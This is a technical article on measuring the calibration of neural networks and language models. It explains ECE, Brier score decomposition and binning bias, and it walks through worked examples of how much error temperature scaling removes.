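# Calibration and temperature scaling in language models: how much of the error a single global fix removes

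## What calibration is and how its error is measured

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and the share of those answers that are correct. Among all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. A model is overconfident when fewer of its answers are correct than its confidence implies, and underconfident when more are.

Weather forecasters had most of the tools for checking calibration long before machine learning researchers did. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), one of the best-known papers on neural network calibration, found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, typically through overconfidence. It also found that a very simple repair, temperature scaling, worked surprisingly well on most datasets. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw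 scores by one fitted number. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that the same adjustment left chat-trained language models fairly well calibrated on several tests. How much of the error temperature scaling removes depends on how error is measured, because the usual measures count different things.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

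A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, for coming next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of option i. With only two options, the difference between the logits settles everything. A lead of 2.2 gives the leading option a probability of 0.90, a lead of 0.4 gives it about 0.60, and no lead gives 0.50.

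A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it further on instructions, human preferences between answers, or rewards for good results to produce a post-trained model. Both kinds of model use a softmax to produce probabilities for the next token, but confidence here means the probability that an answer is right. There are three common ways to derive this confidence from next-token probabilities.

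The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence is to read the probability it gives an answer option. Kadavath and colleagues label the options with letters, so that each answer corresponds to a single token, and take the model's probabilities for the letters. The model has to see the options first, because otherwise it may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither figure would measure its belief in the answer. For open questions, they have the model propose an answer, ask it whether that answer is true or false, and take the probability of "true" as its confidence.

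Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If seven of ten samples name the same person, the sampled-answer confidence is 0.7. This method needs no access to the logits and counts paraphrases as the same answer, but it requires many runs per question.

One can also ask the model to write down its confidence as a number, which is called stated confidence. This can be combined with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model begins to write a decimal, and the experimenter averages the ten possible next digits, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of taking the digit it would have written.

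Comparisons of these methods have reached conflicting verdicts, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, trace some of this disagreement to the prompt used when measuring confidence. They measured the token probability of answers from five open models on four question sets, changing only the text before each answer and keeping the answer and its mark as right or wrong fixed. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. A calibration figure for a language model therefore means little unless the prompt is reported with it. Results were steadier for four of the five models on multiple-choice questions, where the prompt already asks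 for a letter.

### The formal condition and the reliability diagram

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test can check this directly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share exactly the same value. Evaluators instead sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The plain diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

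The condition above covers only the model's most probable answer, but the other probabilities can matter too. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe a diagnostic system that gives a benign tumour 50% and an aggressive cancer 10%. A doctor would want to be able to trust the 10% as well. The strictest condition requires the whole list of probabilities to be right jointly. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, note that almost nobody uses it, because it is so hard to compute. The examples below cover only the most probable answer.

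### One example through every measure

Suppose a model answers 200 two-option questions. On 100 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 70 right. On the other 100 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 50 right. Its overall accuracy is 0.60 and its average confidence is 0.75. The reliability diagram has two points, both below the diagonal.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. With nₖ answers in group k, average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ,

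ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |cₖ − aₖ| = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

**RMS calibration error** squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so that large gaps count for more:

√(0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.1²) = √0.025 = 0.158.

Kadavath and colleagues consider this version better motivated in theory, though less common. The practical argument for it is that a few very wrong confidences tend to do more harm than many slightly wrong ones.

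**Log loss** doesn't require sorting answers into groups. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct option, averaged over all questions. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer adds 0.105 to the total and a wrong one adds 2.303. The average over the 200 questions is 0.739, and the 30 confident mistakes account for almost half of it. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would produce a lower, and therefore better, log loss of 0.693. Fitting a temperature means finding the value that minimises log loss.

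**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The squared differences sum to 70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9² = 25 in the first group and 50 × 0.4² + 50 × 0.6² = 26 in the second, so the score is 51/200 = 0.255. A model that always gave 0.5 confidence would score 0.25, which is again better. Some definitions sum over all options, which doubles the score for two-option questions.

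Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and decomposing the Brier score shows what ECE leaves out.

### Splitting the Brier score

Take one group of answers with the same confidence c and with accuracy a. For each answer,

c − y = (c − a) + (a − y).

Squaring gives (c − a)² + 2(c − a)(a − y) + (a − y)². Now average over the group. The first term is the same for every answer. The middle term vanishes, because y averages to a. The last is the variance of a quantity that is 1 with frequency a and 0 otherwise, which is a(1 − a). Adding up the groups by weight,

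Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/n) aₖ(1 − aₖ).

The first sum is the calibration term, which is the square of the RMS calibration error and equals 0.025 in the example. The second is the refinement term, which equals 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.230. The two terms add up to 0.255. The split is exact only when every answer in a group has the same confidence, so it is approximate for bins of similar confidences.

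*Calibeating* (2022) describes refinement as the lowest Brier score that can be reached by relabelling the groups. Changing 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.5 removes the calibration term but leaves the refinement term at 0.230. To score below that, the model would have to put more of the right answers in one group and more of the wrong ones in the other. Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probability Estimation*, connect refinement to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

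In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a three-term version, which splits the refinement term into uncertainty and resolution. A forecaster who knew only the overall accuracy of 0.60 would score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the uncertainty term. The model's two groups differ in accuracy, which lowers the score by 0.01 (the resolution term), but miscalibration raises it by 0.025, giving 0.24 − 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.255. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the resulting rule of thumb that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration term, and this model's resolution of 0.01 is below its calibration term of 0.025.

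### The model that always states its average

Suppose the same model gives the same 200 answers but attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every one. All the answers now fall into a single group with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE and RMS error are both zero. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. *JUCAL* (2026), a work on uncertainty in classifiers, describes this method of replacing every top probability with the average accuracy and calls it "absurd", because it keeps the accuracy and brings ECE to zero while discarding all the model's information about individual cases.

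AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, distinguishes the original model from the constant one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The original model has 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,500 pairs, lower confidence in 1,500 and equal confidence in 4,600, so AUROC is (3,500 + 2,300)/9,600 = 0.604. For the constant model, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance.

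| Confidence attached to the same 200 answers | ECE | RMS error | Log loss | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.15 | 0.158 | 0.739 | 0.255 | 0.604 |
| 0.6 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 (each group's accuracy) | 0 | 0 | 0.652 | 0.230 | 0.604 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, and the first and third have the same AUROC because it depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. The Brier score and log loss differ across all three rows, but neither score alone shows whether the error comes from poor calibration or poor discrimination.

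Real models show the same pattern. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares stated confidence with recalibrated token probabilities. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27. A fitted map that never reverses the order of the confidences cut this to between 0.005 and 0.032. But stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for the token probabilities, and this kind of recalibration does not close that gap.

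Optimizing for calibration error alone can make predictions worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examines a recalibration method for image classifiers that an earlier study had ranked first on a version of ECE. The method replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin and does not make the results sum to one. On a standard 100-class image dataset, averaged over seven networks, the calibration term of the Brier score fell by more than 90%, but the Brier score itself more than doubled and accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%.

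The Brier score is therefore a better overall measure than ECE. Liu and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where, unlike in real datasets, they knew the true probability of every outcome. The Brier score closely tracked how far a model's probabilities were from the true ones, while ECE and the area under the curve did not. ECE is still the standard measure for the narrower question of whether outcomes given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time.

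### Why an ECE figure is uncertain

The predictions in the example fell into two distinct groups. Real confidences spread over the whole range, so whoever measures calibration has to choose bins, and binning distorts the measured error in two opposite ways.

Wide bins hide errors when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within them. If the model had also got 70 right in its second group, it would have been underconfident there by 0.1, and ECE with separate bins would still be 0.15. With all 200 answers in one bin, average confidence would be 0.75 and accuracy 0.70, giving an ECE of only 0.05. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can understate the true error but never overstate it, and they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In practice, one recalibrated image model had an error of about 0.02 when measured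 with the customary 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 100 questions at 0.9 confidence will rarely get exactly 90 right. It may get 87 or 92, and because ECE takes absolute values, misses in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. With the example's split of 100 answers at 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.03. If its 200 answers instead had confidences near 0.75 and were spread over ten bins of 20, the average would rise to about 0.08.

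Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating models whose true calibration error they had set. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a repair has worked. Reliably detecting a true error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were detectable.

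*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) derives the bias for squared gaps. When all answers in a bin share one confidence, the bias is the variance of the outcomes divided by the number of answers, or a(1 − a)/n for accuracy a and n answers. In the example that is 0.0021 for the first group and 0.0025 for the second, so chance alone accounts for roughly 0.0023 of the measured calibration term of 0.025. Debiased estimators subtract an estimate of this bias. The bias is largest when accuracy is near one half, so it differs between models of different accuracy. In one family of image networks, ECE after temperature scaling either rose or fell with the error rate, depending on the number of bins.

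The error estimate also depends on where the bin boundaries are. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. Many models give most of their answers with very high confidence, so the top bin holds nearly all of them and the others hold a few noisy cases. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins consistently less biased on realistic simulated data. Posocco and Bonnefoy, using test sets of 30 to 500 examples, found that equal-mass bins on their own did worse for the preferred answer, probably because the shifting boundaries add variance. The two results are compatible, since Roelofs and colleagues concentrated on bias, and Posocco and Bonnefoy looked at how far off an estimate can be in an unlucky draw. Equal-mass bins look like the better default for thousands of answers, but the case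 for them is weaker with a few hundred. At the smallest sizes, Posocco and Bonnefoy advise against measuring calibration at all.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose choosing the number of bins from the data, by adding bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for language models. Small differences between ECE values from different papers mean little, because binning conventions still vary. For example, Guo and colleagues use equal-width bins, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins of equal mass.

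In language models, the choice of ECE estimator may matter less than the prompt. Kim and Kang found that switching between four ways of computing ECE changed the measured gap between stated confidence and token probability by at most 0.027, while changing the prompt before the answer changed it by 0.287.

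## How temperature scaling works and what it leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and lowers the model's confidence, while a temperature below 1 widens those differences and raises confidence. As T grows without limit, the probability of each of the K options approaches 1/K. As T approaches zero, the probability of the leading option approaches 1.

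The logits themselves are not necessary. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total gives the same result:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

This works because the logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a constant that all the options share, and subtracting a shared constant doesn't change the softmax output. A temperature of 2, for example, takes the square roots of the probabilities before rescaling them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.949 and 0.316, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1.

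The name comes from statistical physics. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out that the same formula gives the probability that a physical system is in each of its possible states, with the negative logit as the state's energy. Heating the system spreads the probability more evenly across those states.

### Fitting the temperature

To fit T, an evaluator needs questions with known answers that the model did not train on. The evaluator runs the model on them once, stores the logits, and searches for the T with the lowest average log loss. The model's weights do not change. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second.

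Training usually minimises log loss too, but minimising it again helps because the second fit uses held-out questions. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower its training loss further just by becoming more confident about them. On held-out questions, that confidence increases the loss wherever the network is wrong.

The search is easy because the log loss has a simple shape. Write β for 1/T. For one question whose correct option is y,

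log loss = log Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) − βz_y

and its slope, as β changes, is

Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − z_y,

where pⱼ are the rescaled probabilities. The first term is the average logit under those probabilities, and the second is the logit of the correct option. The slope itself changes at a rate equal to the variance of the logits, which can't be negative. The log loss is therefore convex in 1/T, which means that it curves upwards everywhere and has no false minimum for a search to get stuck in.

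Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one best temperature if the model makes at least one mistake on the fitting set and its logits carry some information. A mistake makes the log loss grow without limit as T approaches zero, which rules out endless sharpening. If the correct options had below-average logits overall, the log loss would keep falling as T rose, and the best fit would make every option equally likely.

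As a function of T, the log loss has a single minimum but is not convex. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) recommends searching over 1/T by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval to find where the slope is zero. A faulty implementation can make predictions worse, even though it fits only one number. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison over 2,184 experiments with two-class tabular data. The original implementation of temperature scaling had a convergence problem and raised the Brier score by 0.0063 on average, while a sound implementation lowered it by 0.0018.

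At the best temperature the slope is zero, so the average logit of the correct options equals the average logit under the rescaled probabilities. Statisticians call this moment matching. With two options it takes a more intuitive form. If Δ is the leading option's lead in logits, c the rescaled confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over the fitting set

Σ Δ × (c − y) = 0.

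Fitting the temperature balances confidence against accuracy overall, with more weight on questions where the model's top answer had a large lead over the others. Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at each level of confidence, which the fit doesn't guarantee.

If the model makes no mistakes on the fitting set, there is no such balance point. Every increase in confidence lowers the log loss, so the search drives T towards zero and confidence towards 1. This is correct only if the model never errs, and a perfect score is more likely to result from a small sample: a model that is right 90% of the time gets 20 questions in a row right about 12% of the time. In that case, the procedure would make an overconfident model even more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the fit can never raise confidence. Berta and colleagues instead use a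 form of Laplace smoothing, which in effect treats the labels as slightly uncertain and keeps T above zero.

### The 200 questions after the fit

In the earlier example, the model got 70 of 100 questions right at 0.9 confidence and 50 of 100 at 0.6, with leads in logits of 2.197 and 0.405. The log loss is lowest at T = 2.70, where the leads shrink to 0.815 and 0.150 and the confidences to 0.693 and 0.538. ECE falls from 0.15 to

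0.5 × |0.693 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.538 − 0.5| = 0.022.

Even in this small case, the share of error removed depends on the measure. ECE falls by 85%. The calibration term of the Brier score falls by 97%, from 0.025 to 0.0007, a larger drop because it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The log loss falls from 0.739 to 0.653, close to the 0.652 that the best possible choice of confidence for each of the two groups would give. AUROC stays at 0.604. These figures come from the same answers used to set the temperature, and a proper estimate of the remaining error needs new answers.

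No single temperature can remove the remaining error. Lowering the first group's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 requires a temperature of 2.59. Lowering the second group's from 0.6 to 0.5 would require an infinite temperature, because any lead one option has over the other keeps its confidence above 0.5. The fitted temperature is above 2.59 but stays close to it because the first group has the larger lead. This leaves the first group slightly underconfident and the second slightly overconfident.

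Log loss is also not the only sensible target. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature at which average confidence equals overall accuracy. Such a temperature is easy to find, because average confidence falls steadily as T rises. In the example, the possible targets give these results:

| Target | T | Confidence in the two groups | Average confidence | ECE |
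|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 1 | 0.900 and 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| Lowest ECE | 2.59 | 0.700 and 0.539 | 0.620 | 0.020 |
| Lowest log loss | 2.70 | 0.693 and 0.538 | 0.615 | 0.022 |
| Average confidence equal to accuracy | 3.15 | 0.668 and 0.532 | 0.600 | 0.032 |

In the last row, the average confidence is exactly right only because underconfidence in one group cancels overconfidence in the other. For image networks trained on real data, Clarté and colleagues found that their rule, which matches average confidence to accuracy, gave nearly the same temperatures as the log-loss fit, such as 1.42 and 1.43 for one network and 2.14 and 2.28 for another. For the network whose ECE they plotted against temperature, neither rule gave an ECE near the lowest possible. They don't regard that as a failure, since ECE is not a proper scoring rule. On synthetic data whose labels did not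 follow a softmax-type curve, the two temperatures could differ by about 30%, and matching average confidence gave the lower ECE.

### Why this rescaling and not another

Two results distinguish temperature scaling from the many other ways to make a model less confident. The first uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Mattei and Loureiro show that the smallest change that raises a distribution's entropy to a given level is always temperature scaling, provided that every option has nonzero probability and one option is more likely than any other. The size of the change here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

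One of their examples starts from probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, which have an entropy of 0.36. The smallest change that raises the entropy to 0.9 is scaling with a T of about 2.7, which gives roughly 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62. Guo and colleagues had already derived the method from the related principle that, of all the probabilities that satisfy the moment-matching condition, the rescaled ones have the highest total entropy. Both results make the method a natural choice once the right amount of uncertainty is known, but they don't show that a single T gives each question the right amount.

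Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a fitted matrix and b is a list of offsets. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W multiplies every logit by 1/T and b is zero. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that it is the only linear rescaling that never changes which option has the largest logit.

The proof uses simple logits in which options tie, since tied options must stay tied after the transformation. If all logits are zero, all options tie, so every offset in b must be the same. Ties among two options and among three force the off-diagonal entries within each column of W to be equal. A tie among all options then forces each diagonal entry to exceed the other entries in its column by the same amount, which is 1/T. The rest of W and b adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output.

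A method that is more flexible than temperature scaling and still never changes an answer must therefore be nonlinear, for instance by using a small network to set a temperature for each question. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead gives each token in a language model's vocabulary its own temperature and offset, so it can change the model's answers. Such changes can greatly reduce accuracy. When Guo and colleagues applied matrix scaling to a network that sorted images into 100 classes, the error rate rose from 27.8% to 38.8% because matrix scaling fitted more than 10,000 parameters and overfitted the 5,000 validation images. Temperature scaling left the error rate at 27.8%.

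### The answer stays fixed, but the order of questions may not

Since T is positive, dividing by it never changes which logit is largest. The model's chosen answer to each question therefore stays the same, and so does its accuracy. It is easy to assume that the order of the questions, from most to least confident, stays the same as well. With two options it does, because confidence depends only on the lead:

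c = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

At any temperature, an answer with a larger lead gets higher confidence, so temperature scaling cannot change AUROC or which answers a reviewer would check first.

With three or more options, confidence depends on the lead over every rival, and the order can shift. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a work on models that decline to answer when unsure, gives this example:

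| Question | Lead over each rival | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.7. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the lead over the nearest rival, which is larger for the first question. At high temperatures, it depends on the sum of the leads, which is 3.1 for the second question and 2 for the first. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the order of three images is different at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

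Two questions trade places in the confidence ranking if their confidences tie at any temperature between 1 and the fitted temperature T, so the number of reversals depends on the data and on how far T is from 1. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* understates the number by treating reversals as vanishingly rare, on the assumption that they need an exact tie at the fitted temperature. The differences in confidence are usually small, as they are here, and AUROC on a four-option test should move only slightly.

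Temperature scaling also changes the average probability a model gives each class. Mattei and Loureiro show that a higher temperature makes these averages more even. If a diagnostic model rarely predicts a certain disease and is overconfident that patients are healthy, raising T to correct the overconfidence would also raise the average probability it gives the disease, whether or not the disease is more common than the model's original probabilities implied.

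### When one temperature is exactly right

A single temperature removes all the calibration error when every log-odds is too large by the same factor. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of two options' probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits, so dividing the logits by that factor corrects them all. In the example, the first group's log-odds of 2.197 should have been 0.847, a factor of 2.59, but the second group's 0.405 should have been zero. If the model had got 54 of the second hundred right instead of 50, a temperature of about 2.6 would have removed nearly all the error.

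In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues prove that this condition holds in one idealised case. There are two equally common classes whose data follow bell curves of the same shape, centred on opposite sides of zero. A linear classifier then produces logits that average m for one class and −m for the other, with the same variance s² for both. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds given a logit z are

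2mz / s²

so every logit is off by the same factor, and the right temperature is s²/(2m). The classifier doesn't have to be the best possible one. It need only separate the classes better than chance, and its remaining weakness then shows up entirely as poor refinement.

This result does not hold if the case changes slightly. If one class is more common than the other, the formula also needs a constant, which temperature scaling cannot add. If the two classes have different variances, it also needs a z² term. *Structured Matrix Scaling* tested both additions on its two-class tabular data. Temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0018 on average, adding a constant lowered it by 0.0026, and also adding the squared term lowered it by 0.0034. The three methods did about equally well when there was little data to fit them.

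Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that temperature scaling can fail more seriously when pairs of classes overlap, so that some inputs belong to either class with equal probability, and the model fits every training label with high confidence. For an input in an overlap, such a model strongly favours the class of the nearest training example and gives the other plausible class hardly more weight than the impossible ones. With 100 classes, a temperature that lowers the leading class to 0.5 spreads the other 0.5 over the remaining 99 classes, about 0.005 each, when the other plausible class should have all of it. Even the best T, chosen using the true probabilities, does no better than random guessing as the number of classes grows.

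This result applies to the whole list of probabilities. A single temperature could correctly set confidence in the top answer to 0.5 inside the overlap, but it would make the model underconfident elsewhere. The proof also assumes that the model has fitted its training labels almost perfectly. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass over their data are less prone to this kind of overfitting, but that fine-tuning can bring it back because it often repeats the same examples.

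The theory doesn't explain why a single temperature works so well, and Mattei and Loureiro call the question wide open. Guo and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier for each class and got nearly equal values, which suggests that the networks' miscalibration had only one dimension. Later results with better fitting methods mostly agree. *Structured Matrix Scaling* reports that, on one 100-class image network, a single temperature lowered log loss by 0.961 and a carefully regularized matrix lowered it by 0.970.

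### From Cox to Guo

In 1958, the statistician David Cox used the same formula to test the calibration of two-option forecasts. He fitted the multiplier β, which equals 1/T, and checked whether it differed from 1. A value between 0 and 1 meant, in Cox's words, that the probabilities "vary too much", so the forecasts were overconfident. Medical researchers still use versions of this test to check prediction models.

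In 1999 John Platt used a similar formula to convert the scores of support vector machines, a type of classifier common at the time, into probabilities. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a multiplier a and an offset b, and converts a score z into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))). When the offset is zero, this is temperature scaling for two options.

Guo and colleagues dropped the offset and extended the method to any number of classes. They took the term "temperature" from physics and from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a large one's softened probabilities. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use for calibration, though Cox's test was nearly sixty years older. Their main contribution was to show that adjusting this one number often calibrated modern networks better than much more flexible methods did.

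### Calibration temperature and sampling temperature

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the familiar temperature setting that makes a language model's text more or less varied, but for a different purpose. It fits a temperature to labelled data to correct the probabilities of answers the model has already ranked. Users or developers choose the sampling temperature, usually without labels, and it affects which tokens the model draws at random as it writes.

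The temperature that suits calibration can be very different from the one that suits sampling text. A calibration temperature of 2.7 does no harm when the model is choosing between two letters, but sampling text at 2.7 would flatten the distribution over tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and unsuitable tokens would soon appear. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested how well the spread of models' outputs matched a target distribution. For most models, the share of valid outputs held steady up to a temperature of 1.5 and collapsed beyond it. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen in hindsight, the original models matched the target less well than both fine-tuned versions in ten cases out of twelve.

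Scaling each token is equivalent to scaling the whole answer only when the answer is a single token, such as a letter. Scaling whole answers would mean raising the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum over all possible texts, but there are far too many texts to compute that sum. In practice, software scales and renormalises the probabilities one token at a time.

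Suppose a model has a 0.4 probability of answering just "Paris" and a 0.6 probability of starting with "Perhaps", which leads to ten equally likely continuations. Each of those ten full answers then has probability 0.06. Setting T to 0.5 squares the probabilities before renormalizing. If we scale whole answers, "Paris" has a weight of 0.16 against a total of 0.036 for the other ten, so its probability rises to 0.82. If we scale token by token, "Paris" has a weight of 0.16 against 0.36 for "Perhaps" at the first step, so its probability falls to 0.31. At a temperature of 0.15, token-by-token scaling would make each "Perhaps" answer more probable than "Paris".

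Mattei and Loureiro show that when temperature scaling is applied token by token, a higher temperature sometimes makes the text as a whole less uncertain. In this example, going from T = 1 to T = 2 makes "Paris" more likely as a first word. Nothing uncertain follows "Paris", so the entropy over whole answers falls from 2.05 to 1.96.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examines whether the entropy of a model's own text matches its log loss on human text. Earlier work had proved that rescaling the probabilities of whole texts could make the two match without increasing the log loss, but nobody can carry out that calculation for real texts. The shortcut of lowering the temperature token by token reduces the entropy but increases the log loss.

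Token-by-token scaling can still improve confidence estimates for longer answers if the temperature is fitted for that purpose. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) bases confidence on the probabilities of answers grouped by meaning. A single fitted token temperature improved the calibration of this confidence and did better than more complicated token-level methods. It also improved discrimination, which temperature scaling cannot do for a choice between two options. Changing the token temperature redistributes probability among whole answers, so it can change which meaning is most probable and how the questions rank by confidence.

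## How much of the error one temperature removes

The simplest way to compare results across models and tests is the share of ECE that the temperature removes:

share removed = 1 − (ECE after scaling / ECE before scaling)

ECE before and after scaling should both be measured on held-out questions that were not used to choose T. If ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the temperature has removed 75% of it. Some researchers call this a fourfold reduction, and a k-fold reduction removes a share of 1 − 1/k. The share is negative when scaling makes calibration worse. It should be read alongside the remaining error, because removing 70% of an ECE of 0.37 still leaves 0.11, which is more than some models start with.

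### Image and text classifiers in 2017

Guo and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) before and after temperature scaling for 19 combinations of network and dataset. The median reduction was 72%. For ResNet-110, an image network, ECE on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 16.53% to 1.26%, a 92% reduction. For DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it fell from 6.28% to 1.99% (68%). For a network that sorted news articles into 20 categories, it fell from 8.02% to 4.11% (49%). On a set of Reuters articles, ECE rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

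The error left after temperature scaling varied less between networks than the share removed. All the networks except the 20-category news classifier ended below 2.6%, wherever they had started. The four that started above 10% therefore lost most of their error, between 84% and 92%. One network on the ten-class version of the photographs also lost 90% of its error, though it started at only 3.28%.

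Temperature scaling left the news classifier with an error of 4.11%, while five methods with more parameters left between 3.6% and 9.1%, so using a single parameter does not fully explain the residual. On each of the four text datasets, at least one of these methods did better than temperature scaling, but usually by less than one percentage point. The text test sets had between 1,821 and 7,528 examples, too few by Roelofs and colleagues' measure to detect differences that small, so the ranking of methods on text means little.

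The Reuters result has a similar explanation. The network was wrong on only 3% of the articles and was already well calibrated. On a test set of 2,189 articles, the rise of 0.06 percentage points is equivalent to about one more wrong answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the split of the data or the choice of bins may explain the rise.

### What "low dimensional" miscalibration means

The same experiments included vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier and offset for every class. If a network were overconfident about dogs and underconfident about lorries, vector scaling would shrink the dog logits and stretch the lorry logits, which a single temperature can't do.

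The fitted multipliers came out nearly equal, so vector scaling's extra parameters brought no overall improvement. On ResNet-110 it left an ECE of 1.32%, against 1.26% for the single temperature, and it did worse in 15 of the 19 comparisons. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that a single temperature could correct most of the error even though the network's confidence could have been off in a different way for each of the 100 classes.

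This evidence concerns only differences between classes. The dog multiplier is the same for sharp and blurred images, so the experiment could not detect a network that was well calibrated on easy images and badly overconfident on hard ones. This limitation is more serious for a language model answering multiple-choice questions, because the classes are just the letters A to D and the interesting differences are between kinds of question.

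### Language models choosing between labelled options

Kadavath and colleagues tried the method on language models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer. The calibration curves on three sets of questions looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 brought all three close to the diagonal. With two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%.

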